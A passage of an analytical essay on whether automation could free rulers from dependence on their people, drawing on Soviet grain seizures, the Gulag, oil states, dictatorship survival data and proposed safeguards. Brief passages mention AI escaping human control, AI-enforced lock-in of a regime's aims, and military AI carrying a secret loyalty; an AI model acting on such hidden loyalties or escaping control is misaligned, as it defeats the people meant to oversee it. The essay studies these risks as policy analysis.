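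|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.6 | 1 | 62.5% | 56 | 35 | 21 |
| Surveillance | 0.6 | 0.3 | 85% | 71 | 60 | 11 |
| Automated production | 0.1 | 1 | 91% | 79 | 72 | 7 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.3 | 97% | 90 | 87 | 3 |

Without surveillance or automation, a ruler who took 90% would collect only 23, compared with 35 at the rate that raises the most. Automated production doubles the ruler's revenue and cuts everyone else's income by two thirds. Surveillance raises the ruler's revenue by nearly as much, so a ruler who could use it to stop people from slacking would not have to wait for automated production.

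These values for responsiveness are assumptions. Estimates of how taxable income responds to taxes in rich countries are often closer to 0.25, but they come from ordinary tax rates. People about to lose most of their income may react more strongly.

The model also leaves out investment. Suppose a machine costs 100, lasts ten years and earns 30 a year. At a tax rate of 62.5%, its owner keeps 112.5 in total and makes a small profit, ignoring interest. At 91%, the owner keeps only 27 and would not buy the machine. A ruler who takes 91% must therefore buy machines with state money, as the Soviet Union did, or let the existing ones wear out without being replaced. Owners can also move their money abroad, and skilled people can emigrate.

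This matters most in the automated economy, where nearly all income goes to the owners of machines. Unless the state already owns the machines, a ruler who wants 91% of output has to take it from some of the country's most powerful people.

### Stalin's grain

From late 1929, Stalin's government forced peasants to give up their land and animals and work on collective farms. Naumenko explains in *Stalin's Famine* that officials could search one shared granary more easily than a hundred households, so the government could in effect tax surplus grain at 100%. Peasants then had no reason to grow a surplus.

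The government exaggerated its harvest figures, so *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) reconstructs the actual harvests from formerly secret records. These are its figures for Ukraine, in millions of tonnes.

| Year | Harvest | Taken by the state | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 23.2 | 7.7 | 33% |
| 1931 | 16.8 | 7.3 | 43% |
| 1932 | 9.1 | 4.2 | 46% |

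The state took a larger share each year and ended up with 45% less grain. The model predicts this for a ruler who exceeds the best rate, although the seizures may not explain the whole fall. Some historians blame bad weather, but Naumenko found that weather does not account for the drop in Ukraine and attributes it to collectivisation. Hungry peasants had also eaten some of the seed they needed for 1932.

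After the Soviet state took its share of the 1932 harvest, people in rural Ukraine had about 0.5 kg of grain each per day. By official Soviet standards they needed 0.78 kg, and they would have had 1.01 kg if the state had taken nothing. Roughly seven million people died in the famine across the Soviet Union, about 40% of them in Ukraine, though estimates of the total range from 5 million to almost 11 million. In January 1933 Moscow closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus to stop peasants from leaving.

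Markevich and colleagues also found that where two provinces had similar harvests, the state took more grain from the one with more ethnic Ukrainians, and more people died there. Nobody has found a document in which Stalin orders a famine.

Stalin's regime survived, but it changed its methods. It tied each farm's quota to the area sown, which made the quota more predictable, and let peasants keep gardens and animals and sell what remained after taxes and deliveries. Lenin had made larger concessions in 1921, when peasants resisted grain seizures so widely that the sown area was about 35% smaller than in 1916. Stalin's government had much less to fear from peasants than Lenin's, which had feared for its survival, but it still needed them to farm.

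Even that need had limits. Grain production recovered much sooner than the rural population, and the pattern of tractor deliveries suggests that the state used machines to replace the people who had died.

### Forced labour

Stalin squeezed industrial workers too. Between 1928 and 1937, according to Gregory and Harrison, the government moved nearly 30% of national output from private consumption to investment and its own purchases. Yet Stalin worried constantly about whether workers had enough food and goods, and he personally ordered consumer goods sent to cities where productivity was falling.

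Gregory and Harrison explain this with their own model. Workers make no effort if the wage is low enough, and they do their best at a "fair" wage. A ruler who wants the largest surplus pays something in between, and should err on the generous side, because overpaying at least raises output, while underpaying reduces it and may cause strikes. Gregory and Harrison think this is why the Politburo cut investment in 1933 and 1937.

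In June 1940 the Soviet government made it a crime to miss 20 minutes of work. By 1952 courts had issued 15 million convictions for absenteeism or leaving a job without permission, in a public-sector workforce that had numbered 31 million in 1940. Officials could check whether people were at work, but had little idea how hard they were working. People could become criminals because their bus broke down, yet in eight ministries in 1947, only about 16% of recorded desertions led to a conviction. Workers and managers also covered up for each other, which took time they could have spent producing something.

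The Gulag's labour camps went furthest in taking output without consent. According to Gregory's *An Introduction to the Economics of the Gulag*, they held about 2% of Soviet workers but about a fifth of construction workers, and accounted for 6% to 10% of investment. Prisoners were far less productive than free workers and had to be guarded. There was one guard for every 18 prisoners in 1941 and one for every ten in 1953. Prisoners who missed their targets got less food, which left them too weak to meet the next ones.

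Camp managers gradually went back to rewards. They paid wages and bonuses and shortened sentences for good work, although shorter sentences meant losing their best workers early. Khlevnyuk's *The Economy of the OGPU, NKVD and MVD of the USSR, 1930-1953* cites official figures of 1,005,000 deaths in camps and colonies from 1941 to 1945. Within weeks of Stalin's death in March 1953, Lavrentii Beria, who had long overseen the camps, proposed shutting down almost half of their construction programme by value. The government agreed, and decided to release about a million of the 2.5 million prisoners.

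The Gulag may have been worth more to Stalin than what it produced. *In the shadow of the Gulag* (Miller and Smith, 2015) argues that the threat of imprisonment let the state pay lower wages to everyone outside the camps. Gregory and Harrison doubt that coercion on this scale paid for itself, because the threat of prison is a poor incentive when hard workers are imprisoned too. The people who ran the camps were quick to dismantle them, which supports Gregory and Harrison's view.

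Modern surveillance could fix part of this problem. Software can count the parcels a warehouse worker packs and check whether a worker was late because the bus was late. But it measures routine work best, and routine work is probably also the easiest to automate. It is much harder to tell whether an engineer is stuck on a difficult problem or stalling.

### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

A small workforce can produce a great deal of oil, so oil states are the closest existing test of what rulers do when most of their income doesn't come from their people's work. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on AI and economic power, quotes a comparison of two oil states, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Sultan Qaboos ruled Oman from 1970 to 2020, and Teodoro Obiang has ruled Equatorial Guinea since 1979.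 Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources.

In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Most Equatorial Guineans remained extremely poor, while President Obiang's small entourage kept the oil money. A ruler can evidently take most of a country's income for decades and give the public very little. But Obiang still has to keep his entourage and the security services happy, so he rules with few supporters rather than none.

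Political scientists have disagreed for more than two decades about whether oil generally protects autocrats. In 2001 Michael Ross argued that it does, because oil lets them keep taxes low, reward supporters and pay for repression. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that comparing countries is misleading, since something else may make a country both undemocratic and dependent on oil. They instead followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, 8 showed the pattern Ross would predict, 19 showed the opposite and 26 showed no clear pattern.

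Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They point out that no country produced much oil before 1918, and that until the 1970s foreign companies took most of the profits from developing countries' oil. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Many rulers had the money that the theory is about only after this rise.

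Andersen and Ross also object that Haber and Menaldo cannot determine oil's effect on democracy by looking only at countries that have oil. Those countries became slightly more democratic, but countries without oil became much more democratic. Between 1940 and 1980, the two groups moved to democracy at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil moved to democracy more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often when Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person as oil producers.

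The estimated effect of oil income on democracy depends on the year it is assumed to have begun. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if the assumed start is 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is 1984.

*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) covers 36 countries whose oil production peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Before the peak, their democracy scores followed the average trend for the group. Fifteen years after it, their scores were about 9 points higher relative to that trend, and about 13 points higher in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell by about 10% of GDP in the first ten years after the peak, while protests for democracy became more common. Something else could have caused the rise in scores, but it would have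 to have coincided with peaks at different dates across the 36 countries. Even after the rise, these countries remained much less democratic than those without oil.

Waldner and Smith, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, argue that oil and autocracy would go together today, even if oil never prevented a transition to democracy, if oil helped some small monarchies survive as independent states while similar ones without oil were absorbed by larger neighbours. Smith and Waldner (2021) trace the apparent worldwide pattern to particular events in the Middle East and North Africa. This criticism weakens comparisons between countries more than it weakens the study of declining production, which follows the same countries over time.

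Researchers agree more about how oil affects autocracies that already exist. The University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing* describes research on 1,255 leaders from 1950 to 2010, which found that giant oil discoveries made leaders less likely to lose power only where democracy was weak or absent. In *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, Schmoll and Swenson see no consensus on whether oil harms democracy in general, but substantial evidence that it stabilises authoritarian rule by helping rulers pay off or repress their opponents.

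Paying people off is a way of winning their consent, so the evidence that oil protects autocrats is partly evidence that they use oil money to buy support, not that they can do without support.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine think that AI able to do most jobs would put governments and companies everywhere in the position of an oil state. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten the organisations' hold on power. If AI brought in the money instead, governments would have no financial reason to pay for schools, roads or unemployment benefits. Parents might still want human teachers, for instance, but the state would gain nothing by paying them.

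*The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of it in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If rich countries came to depend as heavily on taxes from AI companies, the intelligence curse would be taking hold. The paper predicts that it would be stronger than the oil curse, because AI does not run out and could also replace the soldiers and officials whom an oil state has to employ.

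*Gradual Disempowerment* draws the same comparison with oil-funded rentier states. An article in *Georgetown Security Studies Review* adds that AI may replace office workers before manual workers, and so weaken the middle class that has often pushed for democracy. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) considers a future in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but treats it as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with very serious consequences.

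When *The Intelligence Curse* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one commenter did not believe the standard account of the resource curse. Another thought that AI capable of automating the whole economy would escape human control and get rid of people, making lost jobs a minor concern. Both objections have some force, but the second is about who would be in charge and gives no reason to think the public would keep its leverage.

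If Andersen and Ross are right, oil began to protect autocrats only when their governments took the profits from foreign companies. Most governments today, however, buy AI from foreign companies and don't collect the profits from it. They could tax local businesses that use it, but a model that runs in another country is harder to seize than an oil well. An AI version of the resource curse would therefore probably appear first in states that have large AI companies of their own, and some of those are democracies. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, and it saved so much of the income that its national fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person.

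### How much production still needs people

Most production still depends on people. The International Labour Organization put workers' share of world income at a little over 52% in 2024, including the earnings of the self-employed. In the United States, employees' pay and benefits make up about half of gross domestic income, the total earned from production in the country. With a labour share of 0.5 and a responsiveness of 1, the most profitable rate for a ruler is 67%, compared with 62.5% when the labour share is 0.6. The 91% in the table would require a labour share of 0.1, far below that of any large economy today.

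The labour share is only a rough measure of how much a ruler depends on workers. In the model, if everyone did half as much work, output would fall by 34% with a labour share of 0.6 and by only 7% with a share of 0.1. Output can fall further in a real economy, because some jobs are essential to the rest. Power station crews earn a tiny part of national income, but almost everything would stop if they stopped working.

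A low labour share can also mean that workers are badly paid rather than unnecessary. Gulag prisoners earned very little and produced nearly all of the Soviet Union's gold.

Workers can also be essential as a group but have little power individually. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners. They do most of the work, but those who cause trouble can lose their jobs and their right to stay, and many people abroad would take their place.

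### Why a ruler might share anyway

Citizens of the Gulf monarchies receive subsidies, public jobs and free services, although foreigners do most of the work. Their governments must therefore have some reason to be generous other than needing their citizens' labor. Eibl and Hertog think the main reason is fear of revolt. Qaboos took power in Oman during a rebellion in the southern province of Dhofar, and rapidly expanded public services while fighting it.

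Drago and Laine accept this explanation but do not find it reassuring. A ruler who shares out of fear can stop when the fear passes, and they expect AI to detect nearly every serious threat and drones to defeat armed uprisings. That would require machines to be reliable at both surveillance and enforcement. Until they are, even a ruler with an automated economy would have some reason to placate the public.

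Automation would also let a regime provide public services for a smaller share of its income. An oil state that earns $8,000 per person and spends $2,000 per person on public services uses a quarter of its income. If automation raised that income to $200,000 per person, the same services would cost 1% of it. A ruler who would lose everything in a revolt should be willing to pay that 1% if it reduced the chance of revolt by more than about one percentage point.

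People might live well on such payments, but they would have no work to withhold if the ruler stopped paying. The ruler also has to believe there is a threat. Obiang could have afforded much better hospitals and schools, but presumably did not think the people who lacked them were dangerous enough for him to provide them.

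## Would such a regime last longer than earlier dictatorships?

A dictatorship can last for decades without AI, as Teodoro Obiang's 47-year rule of Equatorial Guinea shows. Automation would probably make such regimes harder to overthrow by protest. It would do less to protect a ruler from the few people who control the machines, and it might even make a regime less likely to outlive its ruler.

### How dictatorships end

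A ruler can fall without the regime falling, for instance when a party replaces its leader or one general pushes out another. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) listed 280 autocratic regimes and found that only about 45% of leadership changes also ended the regime. About half of the regimes that ended were replaced by another autocracy.

*How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* (Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, 2020) reports that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 but has lasted nearly 25 years since then. Coups ended about a third of the 198 regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, but only about 9% of the 44 that fell between 2000 and 2017. The share ended by protests rose from about 16% to 23%. Another 19 of the 44 lost power through elections, many of which followed mass protests.

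Technology can't explain the whole increase from ten years to 25. A dictatorship that reached its 25th year between 2000 and 2017 began between 1975 and 1992, so it survived its most dangerous early years before digital surveillance existed. Many weaker dictatorships also collapsed around the end of the Cold War, and the sturdier ones that remained raised the average.

Nobody seems to have published comparable worldwide figures for the years since 2017, but coups have continued. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) counts eleven in Africa between 2020 and 2025, some against elected governments. Between 2002 and 2020, the median coup leader handed over power after 22 days. Most leaders of more recent coups have stayed in power or held elections designed to keep themselves in office. Worldwide, coups are still less common than they used to be, according to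 allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem*.

### Does digital repression make regimes last?

Of 91 dictatorships that had been in power for over a year, 37 fell between 2000 and 2017. The survivors used considerably more digital repression on average, which Kendall-Taylor and colleagues took as evidence that technology helps dictators stay in power.

Frantz and colleagues are more cautious in their own working paper, where they scored each regime on digital repression, meaning its control of the internet and social media. Regimes that scored one unit higher, slightly more than a standard deviation, had a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, a large difference given the average risk of 3.7%. But regimes that increased their digital repression over time did not become less likely to collapse, and the difference between regimes was not statistically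 significant under two other common methods.

Long-lived regimes may use more digital repression without lasting longer because of it. North Korea had the highest average digital repression score and Saudi Arabia the fourth highest, and both regimes had lasted for decades before the internet. Tunisia's regime had the third highest score, but protests brought it down in 2011.

There is better evidence that digital repression reduces protest. A one-unit increase in a regime's digital repression score lowered its chance of facing a protest in a given year by four to six percentage points, from an average of 58%. The scores come from experts' ratings and do not cover facial recognition or armed drones, so we can learn little from them about how long a largely automated regime would last.

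### Revolts, coups and divided elites

Automation would reduce the risk of revolt more than it would reduce other threats to a regime's survival. In *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, Dragu and Lupu (2022) model a government and its opponents, who each anticipate how the other will use new technology. The model predicts that governments will put more effort into "preventive repression", the use of methods such as surveillance and censorship to stop an opposition from growing. Egypt's government, for example, greatly expanded its monitoring of the internet after the 2011 uprising and had not faced a comparable movement by 2022. If prevention works, governments will shoot fewer protesters because fewer people will protest, so a fall in killings may not mean that a regime has become gentler.

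Iran's regime failed to prevent protests in January 2026 and survived because its forces were willing to shoot. Armed machines could make such repression more dependable. They could also protect a ruler who loses an election and refuses to leave, which matters because elections ended more dictatorships than protests did between 2000 and 2017.

Automation would reduce the number of people who can carry out a coup, but also the number a coup needs. A general has to persuade other officers to join and hope that the soldiers follow, whereas someone who controls the command software of a robot army may not have to persuade anybody. Rulers have traditionally guarded against coups by dividing their forces. In *The Weakness of the Strongmen* (2026), the historian Stephen Kotkin points out that Vladimir Putin keeps the bodyguard service separate from the main security agencies, as Stalin did. A ruler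 could divide robots between rival commands in the same way, but would then have to trust several commanders not to join forces.

Disagreements within the elite often decide whether a protest succeeds. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, explain that visible divisions encourage people to protest, and security chiefs then have to choose whether to defend the leader. In the countries they studied where long-serving rulers died in office, the elite had generally agreed on using repression. An automated regime would have a smaller elite, so fewer people could fall out with the ruler, but each of them would matter more.

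### When the ruler dies

Many long-ruling dictators stay in power until they die. Among rulers with at least 20 years in power since the Cold War, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that 31% died in office, 24% lost power to revolts and 10% to coups. Half of those who were at least 65 and had concentrated power in their own hands died in office. These figures exclude monarchs.

A ruler's death rarely brings down the regime. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012, and *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports that the regime was still intact a year later in 87% of cases, compared with 43% when dictators left office in other ways. Even where one person had dominated the government, the regime survived about 80% of the time, according to an interview in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023). The people around a dead ruler want to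 keep their jobs, money and protection, so they have a strong reason to agree on a successor quickly.

Automation could make it harder for a regime to outlast its ruler. A ruler who has replaced party bosses and generals with machines leaves few people with the standing to choose a successor or a reason to defend one. If only the ruler can command the machines, control of the country may pass to whoever first gains access to them.

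The ruler could name an heir in advance, but this is dangerous. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe after he seemed to be preparing his wife to take over. Kazakhstan's Nursultan Nazarbayev handed the presidency to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev in 2019 but kept real power as head of the security council, until Tokayev used the protests of January 2022 to push him out. Tokayev needed the elite to change sides, which it did within days, but the heir to an automated state might need only the access codes. The ruler could set the machines to accept the heir only after the ruler's death, but that would give the heir a strong motive to kill the ruler.

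### Money and war

Kotkin argues that authoritarian regimes can survive with little or no economic growth, but not without cash to pay the people who protect them. North Korea, for example, raises money by hacking foreign banks and cryptocurrency exchanges and by sending workers abroad. Automation would make strikes less dangerous and might shrink the payroll. An automated regime would still need money for electricity, spare parts and new chips, and sanctions could cut off the parts and chips.

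Foreign armies have rarely removed long-serving rulers since the Cold War, with Saddam Hussein the obvious exception. A regime with robot soldiers would have less reason to fear mass desertion, which helped bring down Bashar al-Assad in Syria. Its safety would depend instead on whether its machines were as good as its enemies'. A small lead in technology might matter more between robot armies than between human ones, because courage and local support could no longer make up for worse equipment.

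### What has ended total rule

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks the narrower question of why governments that try to control almost every part of life have not kept doing so. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours summarises the answer in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. Some lost wars, as Nazi Germany did, and others relaxed their control when a new leader took over, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin and China after Mao.

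Regimes usually survive a ruler's death, but the way they treat people can change a great deal. The Soviet Communist Party held power for 38 years after Stalin died, yet within months of his death it had released about a million prisoners.

Caplan thinks the example of freer countries makes succession harder to control. In an excerpt on Econlib (2005), he argues that a totalitarian state has to expose its future leaders to "demoralizing outside influences" or fall dangerously behind its rivals. Mikhail Gorbachev, for instance, travelled in Western Europe in the 1970s and wondered why people there lived so much better than Soviet citizens. Caplan therefore sees the greatest dangers as technology that solves the problem of succession and movement towards a world government, because a world government would leave no freer country to learn from or lose a war to.

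North Korea is a difficult case for this theory. Power has passed from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011, and the regime remains about as repressive as ever despite sharing a border with a much richer democracy. Its isolation has left it far behind South Korea, as Caplan would expect, but nuclear weapons and Chinese support have so far protected it from the consequences. Family succession may also help, since Kotkin notes that hereditary autocracies tend to be more stable.

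On Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. The chapter raises this to 25% if the number of independent countries falls to one, and lowers it to 0.1% if the number does not fall. These are personal guesses, but the gap between the last two shows how much of Caplan's worry is about world government. For the same reason, Caplan warns that people who want a world government to deal with global catastrophes could create a worse danger.

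### Could AI preserve a regime's aims forever?

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could make succession unnecessary. A regime could store a detailed account of its aims, or an entire AI system that understands them, as digital data that does not change. AI systems could then run the regime's institutions, check one another and return to the stored original whenever one of them drifted. If most of the world's economic and military power stood behind these institutions, no outsider could overthrow them. Such institutions might last for millions of years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this would be technically feasible, though that does not mean it is likely.

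The easiest step to accept is the first, that keeping several copies of an instruction can protect it from corruption. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted before the next check. With three independent copies and majority rule, a corrupted version wins only if at least two copies fail in the same way, and the chance of that is below 0.03%. Repairing any bad copy after each check keeps the risk low.

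Human institutions can't keep applying rules as their founders intended, because people die and their successors interpret the rules differently. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, compares an AI-enforced constitution to asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant, instead of leaving the interpretation to the Supreme Court.

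Present-day dictatorships are far less durable than this. If the yearly risk of collapse stays constant, a regime's average lifetime is one divided by that risk. The table compares the average risk that Frantz and colleagues found, the lower risk associated with more digital repression, and the risk that would give a regime an even chance of lasting 1,000 years.

| Yearly risk of collapse | Average lifetime | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
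|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 27 years | 15% | Practically none |
| 2.4% | 42 years | 30% | Practically none |
| 0.07% | About 1,400 years | 97% | 50% |

Even if digital repression caused the whole difference between the first two rows, it would add only about 15 years. Reaching the third row would require cutting the average risk by a factor of about 50, and today's surveillance tools give no reason to expect that. The case for permanent rule depends on AI that could run an army, a government and an economy, and maintain itself, without human help. It also assumes that the AI has the aims its makers intended, since perfect copying would also preserve any hidden flaw or secret loyalty.

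A ruler who wanted the automated system's aims to be permanent would have to give up the power to change them, because a successor, or someone who stole that power, could use it too. Nobody could then correct a mistake in the original instructions.

### Bad information and exposed abuses

AI might also shorten a dictator's rule. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that it could make the dictator's dilemma worse. Machine learning is a poor substitute for the critics a ruler has silenced, because the ruler's beliefs influence what data officials collect and what they ask the system to look for. A model trained on arrest records, for instance, will send police back to the groups they already suspect, and the new arrests will seem to confirm its predictions. If the people affected can't complain in public, as they could in a democracy, the dictatorship's error may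 grow until it causes unrest.

Some of this happens without AI. In early 2020, officials in Wuhan punished a doctor who had warned of a new virus. They reported no new cases until after important political meetings, even though China had an online disease-reporting system. Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty relied on big data and AI, but some officials met their targets by moving poor people into city flats, where they became poor again.

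More capable AI could correct part of the problem. *Spirals of Delusion* appeared before ChatGPT, and its account of what machine learning can't do is out of date. A current model could compare officials' reports with satellite images, electricity use and foreign news to detect false figures, but this would help only if the ruler allowed such findings to be reported and believed them.

How often bad information brings down a regime is also uncertain. A dictator's false beliefs seem to be much more dangerous to the population than to the dictator. Mao stayed in power after the Great Leap Forward, which killed tens of millions of people. Putin's misjudgement of Ukraine in 2022 led to a long war and, 16 months later, to a mutiny, which he survived.

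AI and other digital tools can also help a regime's opponents. Feldstein and Joshi (2026) argue in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* that these tools help citizens organise and make corruption harder to hide. In Hungary, people exposed corruption and got around state-controlled media, which contributed to the government's election defeat. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters used smartphones and social media to turn anger at nepotism into mass movements.

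Social media played a larger part in these examples than AI did, and the governments concerned still depended on voters or on soldiers who could refuse to shoot. Exposing a ruler's corruption works only if somebody who learns about it can act on it. Feldstein and Joshi also report that digital repression is spreading. The average country's score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and they attribute much of this to AI, which poorer governments can now afford.

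AI may have its greatest effect in countries that are not yet dictatorships. Carrozza and colleagues think AI has neither perfected nor weakened control in established autocracies, but that it gives a shortcut to elected leaders who are turning authoritarian. These leaders can buy surveillance systems that China took decades to develop, and a later government may find the systems hard to remove. AI could therefore increase the number of dictatorships even if it does little to make each one last longer.

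## What could stop a government from becoming independent of its people?

Most of the proposed safeguards are laws, which a ruler who controls parliament and the courts can repeal or ignore. They may keep an accountable government dependent on its people, but they can do little about a regime that is already independent. The main exceptions are measures that outsiders control, such as export bans and the terms on which foreign companies rent out their AI models.

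| Kind of work | Main proposals | Who would have to adopt them | Effect on a regime already in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing | Human control of weapons, limits on armed police robots | Legislatures, or states by treaty | Very little |
| Watching | Limits on buying data and on face recognition, export controls | Legislatures, and countries that sell the technology | Export controls can raise its costs |
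| Administering | Protection for officials who refuse, several AI suppliers, logs | Legislatures and government buyers | Very little |
| Any work done by AI | Usage limits, models trained to refuse | Developers | Some, if it rents its models |
| Producing | Public ownership, guaranteed income | Legislatures, sometimes companies | Very little |

### Keeping people in charge of weapons

In the United States, the main limit on autonomous weapons is a Defense Department directive, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The department could withdraw it at any time, so Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes putting stricter limits into law. Congress could cap the amount of autonomous force one person may command, or require several people to approve its use. It could also require geofencing, which stops a weapon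 from working outside a set area, so an army's robots could fight abroad but not in its own cities.

Shared approval works only if the people who share it are independent of the ruler. Suppose five officers hold keys, and three of them must agree before armed robots can enter a city. If each officer has a 30% chance of approving an illegal order and they decide separately, the order goes through about 16% of the time. If the ruler has chosen officers who would each approve it 90% of the time, it goes through 99% of the time, compared with 90% if one of them decided alone. Requiring all five to agree cuts the 16% to 0.2% and the 99% to 59%, but then a single officer could block a lawful response to an invasion.

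Some places already limit armed police robots. North Dakota has banned lethal weapons on police drones since 2015, though it allows less lethal ones such as tear gas. San Francisco's supervisors voted in November 2022 to let police use robots to kill in emergencies, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. These rules apply only to state and city police, so they would not stop a president from using such robots with federal forces.

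Six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and China's Unitree, also pledged in October 2022 not to arm their general-purpose robots. But buyers can attach guns themselves, and in 2024 Chinese soldiers took part in an exercise with a rifle-carrying robot dog that looked like a Unitree model.

A treaty on autonomous weapons is at least two years away. UN-backed talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting formal negotiations, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted them to begin in 2026. But the talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. *‘You cannot hold a machine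 accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) says Russia blocked this one, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States.

Most countries supported work on a treaty, and they could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997. The countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out, and members can leave when they feel threatened. Five of Russia's neighbours decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty.

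Even a strong agreement in Geneva might not protect protesters. The convention applies to wars between states and, for members that accepted a 2001 amendment, to civil wars, but not to riots and similar disturbances. Unless the drafters gave the new agreement a wider scope, a government could sign it and still send armed drones against a crowd in its own capital.

### Limiting what a government can see

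US police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a suspect's location records from a phone company, but government agencies can buy similar records from data brokers without one. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warns that AI can now combine such scattered data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. In 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this loophole, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill would have made it harder to watch everybody while still letting police seek a warrant for a particular suspect.

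The European Union's AI Act goes further. It bans social scoring, using profiling alone to predict that a person will commit a crime, and building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. It also bans police from using live face recognition in public places, except to find missing people or victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in certain serious crimes. Police normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority first, but in an emergency they can start without it and request it within 24 hours.

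The bans in the EU's AI Act have broad exceptions. They do not cover systems used only for national security or defence, and the Act lets police search recorded footage under looser rules. Belarus used recordings to imprison marchers years after they had protested. The bans also do not stop European companies from selling the same systems to governments outside the EU.

In March 2025, the month after the AI Act's bans took effect, Hungary's parliament passed a law that let the government ban Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Civil liberties groups argued that the law broke the Act, but the Act did not stop it from passing. In June, well over 100,000 people marched in Budapest anyway, and the police later announced that they would not punish participants. The size of the crowd probably protected the marchers more than the Act did.

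Export controls are one of the few measures that can affect a regime already in power, because other countries impose them. In October 2019 the United States restricted sales of American technology to 28 Chinese organisations over abuses in Xinjiang, including the camera maker Hikvision and the face recognition company SenseTime. Hikvision's revenue still rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024. It might have grown faster without the restrictions, but they clearly did not stop China's police from getting cameras.

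The controls worked better against a company that depended more on the West. The United States restricted exports to the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group in 2021, and the company then cut staff and struggled with its debts. But a government that can't buy spyware from one seller can often find another, and China sells surveillance systems widely. In a 2023 paper on the trade in AI, Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of domestic unrest. Western controls therefore mainly affect parts that China can't yet make as well, especially advanced chips.

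To help people protect themselves, Forethought suggests developing tools for private communication that organisers could keep using after a government turned against them. However, a government can ban such tools or inspect phones for them, as police did in Xinjiang. The tools would also help people plot a coup as well as resist one.

### Officials who can refuse

When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, several military commanders refused orders. Forethought thinks their refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe. The law can protect people who refuse such orders. US law already forbids agencies to punish most civil servants for refusing an order that would require them to break the law, but this protection does not cover employees of the FBI, the CIA or the National Security Agency. Forethought wants to make it easier for national security whistleblowers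 to talk to Congress.

These protections do little if software takes over the official's job. Developers could train AI to obey both the law and its user, which researchers call law-following AI. They would first have to settle which laws it should follow, and how sure it must be that an order is illegal before it refuses. A deeper problem is that repression is often legal. A law-following system in Iran would send out headscarf warnings because the law requires headscarves. Forethought also mentions a narrower rule, that government AI must not help anyone undermine the constitutional order, though it admits that this would be hard to judge.

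Forethought also proposes that governments log everything their AI systems do and use software to report suspicious behaviour to a court or legislative committee. AI may be easier to audit than human officials because it automatically leaves records. But a ruler could use the same logs to identify officials who had used the system to collect evidence of abuses, so it is very important who can read the logs.

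Forethought's earlier report on coups recommended buying military AI from several suppliers and never letting one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. A supplier that had built a secret loyalty into its AI would then control only part of the force. But having several suppliers also makes it easier for a government to drop one that objects on principle to how it uses the technology, a drawback the recommendation does not resolve.

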